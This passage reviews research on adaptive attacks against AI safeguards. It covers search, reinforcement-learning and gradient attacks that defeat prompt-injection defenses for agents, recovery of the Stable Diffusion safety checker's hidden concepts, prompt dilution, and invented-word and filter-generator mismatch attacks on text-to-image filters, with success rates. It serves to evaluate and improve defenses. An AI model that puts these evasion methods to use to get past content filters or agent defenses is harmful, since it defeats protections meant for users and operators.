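Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a request to summarize the tools' output. If the agent takes the same action both times, that output probably caused the action, not the user's request.

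### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues consider three settings, which are white-box access, query access with numerical scores, and query access without them. In each setting, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it makes the next batch.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The gradient version uses the slope of the model's loss to help choose which words to replace. In the reinforcement learning version, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favor texts that scored well. This second model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each task. They also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense, a direct application of Kerckhoffs's principle.

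The search version keeps a pool of earlier attempts and prompts a language model to improve on a sample of them. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the search. In the human version, people do all of this by hand.

### Results by type of defense

Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses that protect agents mostly on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, files and travel bookings. They chose 80 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's task, and allowed the search up to 800 queries per case. The table gives the results on two models from 2025. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

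| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Search, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
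| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A developer who used it to test a filter on that model would have measured an attack success rate of zero whether or not the filter worked.

PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would resist even this well if they were tuned to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

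The retrained models did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, and against Circuit Breakers it reached 100 percent on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attack examples, an approach that had already failed for image classifiers.

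To defeat Data Sentinel, the attacker had to evade the detector and make the model do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user had asked about the tone of a message. The redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

The MELON test comes closest to measuring how much attackers gain from knowing about a defense. On the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without any information about MELON and in 95 percent with full knowledge of the paper and code. Secrecy would have stopped some attacks, but most would have succeeded anyway.

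### Five hundred human attackers

Over 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed their attacks into a web page and watched the agent respond. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

The participants together succeeded on all 29 of the scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, so it overstates the human advantage. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The organizers had not told participants that a defense might be present, so people were adapting to what they saw rather than to a design they had read about.

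The share of individual submissions that worked was much lower. In one pair of tasks, MELON cut this share from 11.1 to 0.4 percent on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would help against casual attackers. But the share rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent when the organizers added PromptGuard to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the increase probably reflects who submitted and how hard they tried.

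### Why gradients work less well on text

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, relies on being able to change a color value slightly. A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and there is nothing between one token and the next. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a string $x$ that makes the model produce a chosen output $t_1,\dots,t_T$. It does so by lowering the loss

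$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss is small when the model is likely to produce the chosen output. To decide which tokens to replace, the attacker estimates the effect of swapping a token with embedding $e_a$ for one with embedding $e_b$:

$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L + (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a} L$$

This estimate is good for small steps, but the embeddings of two tokens may be far apart. Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $(e-0.5)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 0.25 and the gradient is −1. The only other tokens are at −1 and 2. The formula predicts that moving to 2 will lower the loss to −1.75, which is impossible for a square. The actual loss there is 2.25, and moving to −1 gives the same loss. If $e$ were a color value, the attacker could raise it by 0.1 at a time and reach a loss of zero at 0.5. GCG uses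 the gradient only to narrow the search, then tests many candidate swaps and keeps the best.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls gradient methods the least effective of the automated attacks in the retest. Nasr and colleagues used them on only one of the twelve defenses, RPO, so the retest is weak evidence for a ranking. They do call gradient attacks brittle, though, because the attacks have to convert continuous embeddings into actual tokens.

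A defense that has withstood only gradient attacks may therefore have faced a weak attacker. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks made with GCG, but attacks made with reinforcement learning later got past it every time. Chen and colleagues likewise used fixed attacks and GCG to support their claim that Meta-SecAlign is more secure than its predecessor, though they call it an initial step and not a solution to prompt injection.

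Gradient attacks have since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote the attack algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning published methods. With white-box access to the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, their best algorithm forced a chosen output in all 50 test cases, compared with 82 percent for the best tuned earlier method. On an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the agents' attacks reached a success rate of 80 percent, compared with at most 48 percent for existing methods.

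Part of these models' apparent strength evidently came from poor optimizers. The result also qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The agents automated the optimizer, but people still chose the attack's target output.

### The attacker's budget

Although Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computing power, their search rarely needed much. Where it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

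The budget mattered more against Data Sentinel. The reinforcement learning attacker failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures on repeated attacks against Claude Opus 4.5. In coding tasks, adaptive attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been 99 percent, so some targets are presumably much harder than others.

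### Limits of the retest

The success rates are not comparable across all twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks, models, attacks and definitions of success. They also used a subset of the tasks in AgentDojo. Automated judges could also be misled. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score in a way unrelated to whether the defense worked, so the researchers also had to read the attacks.

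They also left out CaMeL and similar defenses, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the defense's design would have made the attack fail. Such defenses suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted material before it can decide what to do.

### Replies and retests since then

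Meta makes PromptGuard, and Meta researchers helped develop Meta-SecAlign. Three weeks after the retest appeared, Meta published a design rule for agents that assumes developers cannot yet detect prompt injection reliably. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available and doubts that reliable defenses will come soon.

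He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defenses on small models and found that adaptive attacks had a much smaller effect. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from under 6 percent to 50 percent.

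Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. He and colleagues gave their version of the search 200 tries per case, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed, and it succeeded only 57.5 percent of the time even with no defense. Meta-SecAlign lowered that rate to 25 percent, and PromptGuard left it unchanged. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is also uneven, because the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, which He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. Their own new defense kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10 percent, but nobody outside the team ran that test.

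*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) also reports a smaller reduction. It tested three inference-time defenses against an attacker with ten attempts per request. The attacker found 366 texts that worked without a defense and 664 that worked against a defended model, or about 221 per defense. If every setup faced the same number of attempts, the defenses stopped roughly two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

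Defenses that do not depend on a model's judgment have done better so far. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security firm, tested Progent, which checks every action an agent tries to take against fixed rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and a handmade adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. These results are encouraging but far from settled, because the researchers used one weak model and one attack template, and did not try an optimized attack.

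*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defense setups, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter written in ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a reply for a secret the developer already knows, but an image filter has no such string to look for and has to use a classifier to judge what the picture shows.

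## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is an output filter that blacks out pictures that look sexual. Its developers published the code in 2022 but did not document the filter or name the concepts it blocks. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's rule from the code, recovered the hidden concepts, and found easy ways past the filter. Since then, developers of open image models have documented their filters better and added legal terms that require people to use the filters, but anyone running a model on their own computer can still leave the filter out.

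### How the filter decides

The filter first runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because CLIP matches pictures with captions, the embedding of the words "red bus" should be fairly close to the embedding of any picture of a red bus. The developers chose 17 words and short phrases for content they wanted to block, ran them through CLIP's text encoder, and stored only the resulting embeddings in the filter.

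The filter measures how close a picture's embedding $v$ is to a concept's embedding $c$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v,c) = \frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the embeddings' corresponding entries and adds up the products, and the denominator cancels the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP's similarities between pictures and text are low even when the two match well, so the filter's thresholds, one for each concept, are only about 0.2.

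Three further embeddings, which the code calls "special care" concepts, all describe children. If a picture is close enough to any of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Let $\tau_i$ be the threshold for blocked concept $c_i$, and $\sigma_j$ the threshold for special care concept $s_j$. The filter withholds the picture if, for at least one $i$,

$$\cos(v,c_i) > \tau_i - \delta, \qquad \delta = \begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } \cos(v,s_j) > \sigma_j \text{ for some } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

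Suppose a filter blocks "dragon", with a threshold of 0.20, and "fire", with a threshold of 0.19. It also has one special care concept, "castle", with a threshold of 0.21.

| Picture | Dragon similarity | Fire similarity | Castle similarity | Dragon and fire thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dragon on a hill | 0.195 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.19 | Shown |
| The same dragon on a castle wall | 0.195 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 and 0.18 | Withheld |
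| An empty castle | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.19 and 0.18 | Shown |

The dragon scores 0.195 in both pictures, but the castle lowers the dragon threshold to 0.19, so the filter blocks the second picture. The filter shows the empty castle because a special care match cannot block a picture by itself. The adjustment changes the result only for pictures that score within 0.01 of a threshold.

### Recovering the hidden concepts

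Storing an embedding without its word is like storing a password as a hash, as websites do. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can still run a dictionary through the same function and look for matches, which works well if the passwords are ordinary words.

Rando and colleagues used CLIP to compute embeddings for the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of swear words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. If a term's embedding had a cosine similarity of 1 with a hidden embedding, they had found the concept behind it.

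Recovering a hidden phrase from its CLIP embedding is much easier than recovering a password from a real hash, because related phrases have similar embeddings. A word that belongs to the hidden phrase will have an embedding close to the phrase's, whereas the hash of a wrong password doesn't show how close the guess was. When no single word matched exactly, the researchers looked at the ten closest words and guessed the phrase from those.

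The search recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, and the best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. It also recovered two of the three special care concepts. Computing the embeddings and similarities took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. Finding out which version of CLIP the filter used may well have taken longer, because the developers had not documented that either, and the information was in code changes they had not yet merged.

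After the paper came out, the researchers learned that a plain list of the concepts was already public in an online repository belonging to LAION, the nonprofit that assembled Stable Diffusion's training images. Nothing linked to the list or connected it with the filter. The list confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases.

### Violence, dilution and false alarms

All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, so the filter did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children. The special care concepts did not change this, because they only tighten the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts. The filter also allowed realistic pictures of real people in invented situations, which OpenAI's DALL·E prohibited at the time.

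It often missed sexual content too, particularly when the picture contained a lot of other things. Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. The filter summarizes the whole picture in one embedding, and every object and background detail affects the direction of that embedding. As a simplification, suppose it has a part of length $a$ pointing toward a blocked concept, and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it for everything else in the picture. Then

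$$\cos(v,c) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=4$, the similarity is 0.24, which is above a threshold of 0.20, so the checker flags the picture. If unrelated detail raises $b$ to 6, the similarity falls to 0.16 and the picture gets through, although the forbidden part has not changed.

One diluted prompt produced explicit pictures that passed the filter about half the time, so a user would need only a few tries. Rando and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not measure a success rate over a large set of prompts, so their examples don't establish how often the filter fails in general. Still, an attacker needs only query access to use dilution and doesn't need to know the blocked concepts.

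The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Pictures of Trump happened to lie close to one of the blocked concepts in CLIP's embedding space. The filter also blocked some abstract images.

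Changing the thresholds cannot fix the filter, because it makes both kinds of error. Lower thresholds would catch more diluted pictures but also block more harmless ones, and higher thresholds would do the reverse. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting each picture into parts and checking them separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. They also suggest checking the prompt, which would make it harder to evade the filter by rewording a request.

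Checking parts of a picture separately would probably reduce dilution, but it gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each part of a harmless picture has an independent 1 percent chance of setting off the filter, a picture cut into ten parts has a nearly 10 percent chance.

### What a better filter can fix

Narrow coverage is the easiest of these problems to fix, since the developers could have added concepts for violence. Poor classification is harder to fix, as research on adversarial examples shows, but a better classifier would make fewer mistakes. Neither change would stop someone who runs the software from leaving the filter out.

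The safety checker is a separate network that receives the picture after the decoder has finished it. The generator needs nothing from the checker, so a user with a copy of the code can skip that step and still get the same pictures. The release history also shows how separate the two are. Stability AI, the company behind the release, announced access for researchers on August 10, 2022, and released the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the safety checker only three days before the public release. (Some researchers have since built filters into the decoder itself, so that there is no separate step to skip.)

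Let $p$ be the chance that a prompt makes the model produce a forbidden picture, and $q$ the chance that the filter misses it. Then

$$P(\text{the user gets a forbidden picture}) = \begin{cases} p\,q & \text{with the filter}\\ p & \text{without it}\end{cases}$$

If $p$ is 60 percent and $q$ is 50 percent, the user gets a forbidden picture 30 percent of the time. A filter that misses only 2 percent lowers this to 1.2 percent. Without the filter, the figure is 60 percent, no matter how good the filter was.

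A better filter is still worth having because many people use image generators through websites and apps, where the operator runs the software and users cannot remove the filter. Rando and colleagues worried mainly about developers who built such services on Stable Diffusion and might have trusted its filter. They concluded that the filter was probably unsuitable for applications that need high safety standards. People who run the model themselves would also have less reason to switch off a filter that raised fewer false alarms.

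Reducing $p$ requires changing the model. Rando and colleagues argue that removing sensitive pictures from the training data is likely to prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter. Removing them also affects people who skip the filter, unless those people train the model further.

### The case for documentation

When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it.

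An app developer who does not know what a filter covers cannot judge what other safeguards the app needs. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from improving the filter or checking whether it blocks things it shouldn't. A hidden list of concepts could be used for political censorship as easily as for blocking nudity. Rando and colleagues therefore asked developers to document their safeguards, name a contact for people who find new failures, and keep a public record of known ones, similar to the databases of software vulnerabilities.

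The argument for documentation seems much stronger here. An attacker could recover the hidden words with about a minute of computing, and dilution worked without them. The thresholds were already in the public code. But an honest developer had to experiment or run a dictionary attack to find out whether the filter covered violence. The filter's developers could have put a warning in front of the list to limit exposure to explicit language.

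### Filters and licenses in the FLUX models

Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team includes people who worked on Stable Diffusion, publishes the FLUX family of image models. Its documents from 2025 and 2026 describe the filters much more openly than Stable Diffusion's documents did. They also distinguish hosted models, which run on the company's servers, from models whose weights people can download.

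NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev* reproduces the documentation for an image editor that Black Forest Labs released in 2025. On the hosted version, Hive, an outside company, supplies filters against child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people made without their consent. Customers cannot adjust or remove these filters, but they can adjust others, such as the one for gore. The downloadable version also comes with filters, but Black Forest Labs has to rely on its license to make people use them.

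The company took the same approach with FLUX.2 [dev], a model with 32 billion parameters released in November 2025. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the download includes filters that check inputs and outputs for sexual content and for material that infringes intellectual property. The license requires users to run filters or review the pictures by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to verify that they do.

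Such checks can reach only a small share of users. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model, has recorded more than 223,000 downloads in one month, though one person may account for many of them. People must share their contact information before downloading, but the license allows them to pass on copies, so the company cannot know everyone who has the model.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content or to have someone review the output before anyone distributes or displays it. Users may use the company's filters or their own. The company supplies its filters "with all faults" and does not promise any particular result from them.

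A hobbyist who reviews every picture before sharing it would seem to meet the requirement without running a filter. But another clause forbids users to circumvent or remove any protection the company uses with the model, so it is unclear whether the hobbyist may switch off a filter that came with the download.

Breaking the terms ends the license automatically and can make the user liable for the company's losses, which gives an identifiable business a good reason to comply. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require companies that pay to run FLUX [dev] models themselves to make the same choice between filtering and review. An anonymous user who wants forbidden pictures has little to fear from losing the license, and the software keeps working without it.

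Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that people can run open models without appropriate safeguards, sometimes on home computers, and that nobody can withdraw every copy if a weakness is discovered later.

The company requires filters for its most capable open models, but it released the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not mention filtering. A filter requirement is hard to combine with an open-source license because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licenses that restrict what people use the software for. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) accordingly lists the FLUX.2 [dev] license as not approved by the Initiative.

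Because Black Forest Labs cannot count on filters, it also tries to make its models less likely to produce forbidden pictures. It removes nude and pornographic pictures and known abuse material from the training data, then trains the models further to suppress certain concepts. It hired the testing firm Cinder to try nearly 4,000 prompts on its five FLUX.2 models and on open models from other companies, and people judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the others, and that the further training had removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions. The [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities.

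Cinder's evaluation is useful evidence about people who download a model and use it unchanged, with or without a filter. The prompts included disguised and indirect requests, but Cinder ran the same evaluation on every model, so it was closer to a static attack than to one designed for FLUX.2. It also did not cover fine-tuning, so it could not confirm the company's expectation that its safeguards will make harmful fine-tuning more difficult. The remaining vulnerabilities nearly disappeared when Cinder added the ordinary moderation that hosted services use, but a private user can leave that moderation out.

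In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters and runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) explains that the release includes a version meant for fine-tuning. The release has a separate license, the FLUX Kommunity License, so the terms for FLUX.2 do not automatically apply. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that the company again filtered the training data, added safety training and had Cinder test both versions, and that developers remain responsible for how they deploy the model.

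Black Forest Labs offers its newest model on more restricted terms. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (December 3, 2026) describes access through the company's servers and weights that businesses can license, fine-tune and run on their own computers.

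## Prompt filters and the SafeGuider test

A prompt filter runs before the generator starts, so refusing a request takes almost no computation. But the filter has to predict from the words alone what the generator will draw, and an attacker can exploit any difference between that prediction and the actual image.

### One prompt, two representations

Most prompt filters are separate from the generator. A filter may be a list of forbidden words, a small text classifier or a large language model, and each has its own way of turning text into something it can judge. Let $E_F(x)$ be the filter's representation of a prompt $x$, and let $h$ be its decision, 1 to refuse and 0 to allow. Let $E_G(x)$ be the embedding that the generator uses. Starting from a forbidden prompt $x$, the attacker looks for another prompt $x'$ with

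$$h(E_F(x')) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad E_G(x') \approx E_G(x)$$

Evading a prompt filter is easiest when the filter is a word list, because an invented word is not on any list. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, splits every string into fragments from its vocabulary, and some meaningless combinations of fragments have an embedding close to that of a real word. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) showed this harmlessly with their own filter, which blocked cats and dogs. They replaced "cat" with an invented word, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 still drew a cat.

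### Searching with queries or gradients

SneakyPrompt finds such words automatically. The attacker has query access to the image generator and a local copy of a public CLIP model, which doesn't have to be the version inside the generator. The program replaces the sensitive words in a prompt with invented ones, submits the result, and uses reinforcement learning to improve its next attempt. A refusal earns a penalty. If a picture comes back, the reward is its similarity to the original forbidden prompt:

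$$r = \cos\left(E_{\text{image}}(\text{picture}),\, E_{\text{text}}(x)\right)$$

The attacker needs no information about how the filter works, so the same search can be used against prompt filters and output filters.

On Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt beat four of six filters every time. It needed about two queries on average against a keyword list and about ten against the original safety checker. It succeeded least often against a text classifier, but still beat it 79 percent of the time, with an average of 20 queries. Against DALL·E 2, whose filter was secret, it succeeded 57 percent of the time with an average of 24 queries. For comparison, Yang and colleagues reran Rando and colleagues' handwritten diluted prompts, and about a third got past the safety checker.

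Attackers can also reuse a successful prompt. A prompt filter will allow the same text every time. Reused prompts got past output filters at most about 70 percent of the time, because each run starts from new noise and produces a different picture. Reused prompts always worked on DALL·E 2, which suggests that its filter depended mainly on the text.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, used gradients instead. Their attack requires white-box access to a text encoder but not to the filter. It solves

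$$\max_{x'}\; \cos\left(E_G(x),\, E_G(x')\right) \quad\text{with no forbidden word in } x'$$

The search is the greedy coordinate method that GCG uses against chatbots. It never has to run the denoising network, which keeps it cheap. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the usual computing time at around 12 minutes, about twice that of its own attack, which ran on one consumer graphics card. With ten queries per prompt, MMA-Diffusion reached a success rate of 83 percent on Midjourney and 90 percent on Leonardo.Ai, two commercial services that screen prompts with AI. (A second version, for image editing, slightly alters the picture that the user uploads so that the edited result scores below the safety checker's thresholds.)

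MMA-Diffusion's prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words and fragments, which a classifier can learn to recognize. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes a text filter tested on prompts supplied by MMA-Diffusion's developers. Nine of ten versions of the filter missed less than 3 percent of them. However, the test was static, meaning that the prompts were not adapted to get past the filter.

### Attacking without any queries

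Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy and use it to build prompts without querying the target. They look for changes that make a concept much harder for the filter to recognize but leave it about as recognizable to the generator.

Many text classifiers are based on BERT, a language model whose tokenizer replaces any string it cannot break into known pieces with a single "unknown" marker. CLIP's tokenizer never does this, because it can fall back on individual bytes. An altered spelling can therefore remove a word from a BERT-based filter's input while leaving enough of it for a CLIP-based generator to use.

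The models also handle whole sentences differently. A filter built on a large language model accounts for negation and context, while CLIP treats a prompt more like a bag of words. A language model would interpret "a castle with no dragon" as a request for a castle, but the prompt's CLIP embedding would probably be close to that of a prompt asking for a dragon, so the generator might well draw one.

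Li and colleagues collect possible changes to a prompt, discard those that do not exploit a mismatch, and use an evolutionary search to combine the rest. Since they cannot query the real filter, they use two public filters as stand-ins, a BERT-type classifier and a language model, and take the higher of the two risk scores. When they used only one stand-in, the resulting prompts worked well against filters of the same type but poorly against the other type.

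The tests covered 150 prompts and every combination of two filters and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The new attack got past a DistilBERT filter, for which the paper cites DiffGuard, 75 percent of the time. MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past the same filter less than 3 percent of the time, close to DiffGuard's own static result. The new attack got past ShieldGemma, a filter based on a language model, 49 percent of the time.

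To succeed, an attack must get past the filter and also produce an unsafe picture. With four pictures per prompt, the average attack success rate over the six combinations was 29 or 33 percent, depending on which of two detectors judged the pictures. On GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model, the rates were 27 and 40 percent. All of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed GPT-image-2's moderation, the highest rate of any attack, but with one picture per prompt they succeeded 0 or 13 percent of the time.

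The comparison may understate how well SneakyPrompt works. It got past the DistilBERT filter only 33 percent of the time, but that figure was identical for all three generators, so Li and colleagues probably reused one set of prompts instead of running a new search on each system.

### A filter that uses the generator's own embedding

An obvious remedy is to make $E_F$ and $E_G$ the same. If the filter judges the embedding that the generator will use, an altered spelling doesn't help the attacker, because the filter can still recognize any word that the generator can. GuardT2I, a filter from 2024, uses a language model to translate the generator's text embedding back into ordinary words, which can expose a disguised request.

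*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the prompt's embedding directly. CLIP adds an end-of-text marker to every prompt, and its text encoder outputs 77 rows of 768 numbers each. The marker's row gathers information from the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the marker rows of harmless and harmful prompts form separate clusters. On a measure where 0 means that two groups have the same distribution, optimized prompts like MMA-Diffusion's scored 0.993 against harmless ones. Harmful prompts reworded in ordinary language scored only 0.496, so they are evidently harder to tell apart from harmless ones.

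SafeGuider first uses a small neural network to compute a safety score from the end-of-text row. If the score is above 0.5, the generator proceeds as usual. If the score is lower, SafeGuider edits the prompt instead of refusing the request. It searches for words to remove until the rest of the prompt scores as safe but still resembles the original, and the generator draws that. The network's training and test data came from 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 reworded harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion.

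The table shows how often each filter missed a harmful prompt or blocked a harmless one in Qi and colleagues' tests. I2P is a collection of prompts from online communities, and P4D is an attack on steering during generation. None of the table's three sets of harmful prompts was in SafeGuider's training data.

| Filter | Missed, I2P sexual prompts (%) | Missed, SneakyPrompt (%) | Missed, P4D (%) | Blocked, Conceptual Captions (%) | Blocked, COCO captions (%) |
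|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0 | 33.0 | 70.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0 | 19.0 | 35.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0 | 24.0 | 63.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 |
| GuardT2I | 25.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 72.8 | 47.7 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 40.3 | 35.5 | 28.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SafeGuider | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 (reworded) | 0.2 (reworded) |

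The three commercial services rarely blocked a harmless caption, but they missed most of the I2P prompts. The services were built mainly to moderate written text, and many of these prompts contain nothing explicit. The two open text filters caught more but blocked a large share of harmless captions. GuardT2I also uses the generator's embedding, so using that embedding isn't enough to make a filter good.

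SafeGuider did far better on both counts, though the comparison has limits. Qi and colleagues report one threshold per filter, and a different threshold for GuardT2I would presumably have produced fewer false alarms but more misses. The captions also describe mostly everyday scenes, so a service used by medical illustrators or art students would probably get more false alarms than this test did.

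### SafeGuider's adaptive test

Qi and colleagues then considered an attacker with white-box access to the generator and full knowledge of SafeGuider. They started from the P4D prompts and counted an attack as successful only if the prompt got past the safety score and a detector found nudity in the picture. The attack succeeded for 87.22 percent of the prompts without a defense and 0.46 percent with SafeGuider.

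The simplest attack inserted extra end-of-text markers into the prompt, a trick that works on some chatbots. Its success rate was 0.46 percent.

The main attack adapts MMA-Diffusion by adding a second term to its loss, as Carlini and Wagner did to get past detectors:

$$L = (1-\delta)\, L_{\text{T2I}} + \delta\, L_{\text{SafeGuider}}$$

Here $L_{\text{T2I}}$ is MMA-Diffusion's original loss, which pulls the prompt toward the forbidden content, and $L_{\text{SafeGuider}}$ falls as the filter scores the prompt as safer. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

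With $\delta = 0$, the attack made no attempt to evade SafeGuider, and the success rate stayed at 0.46 percent. With $\delta = 1$, the attack optimized only for evasion, and 7.34 percent of the prompts got past the filter. Only 13.33 percent of those still produced nudity, so the overall success rate was 0.98 percent. The highest success rate, 1.84 percent, came at $\delta = 0.5$.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacker's two goals conflict, because an embedding needs forbidden meaning to produce a forbidden picture but must lose that meaning to evade SafeGuider. The result at $\delta = 1$ supports this conclusion, since most of the prompts that got through had become harmless.

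They also tried skipping the search by replacing the end-of-text row in a harmful prompt's embedding table with one from a harmless prompt. This got past SafeGuider, but they point out that the altered table cannot be converted back into text. Each row depends on other words in the prompt, so no ordinary prompt is likely to produce that combination.

That objection holds for a website where users can only type prompts. Someone running the generator on their own computer could feed in the altered table directly, but they could also delete SafeGuider.

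### How far the result reaches

SafeGuider's score depends on one row of the table, while the denoising network uses the whole table. Qi and colleagues do not report what pictures the tables with the swapped row produced. If those pictures were still forbidden, a table can have a safe-looking summary row and still carry harmful content. It would remain unknown whether an attacker can find a prompt that produces such a table.

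The main attack was poorly suited to finding a prompt that passes SafeGuider and still produces the forbidden image. MMA-Diffusion's loss compares a single vector for each prompt, which CLIP normally takes from the end-of-text row. SafeGuider classifies that same row. If Qi and colleagues kept the loss in this form, one term pulled the row toward the forbidden prompt while the other pushed it away, so the two terms partly conflicted regardless of what the generator would have drawn.

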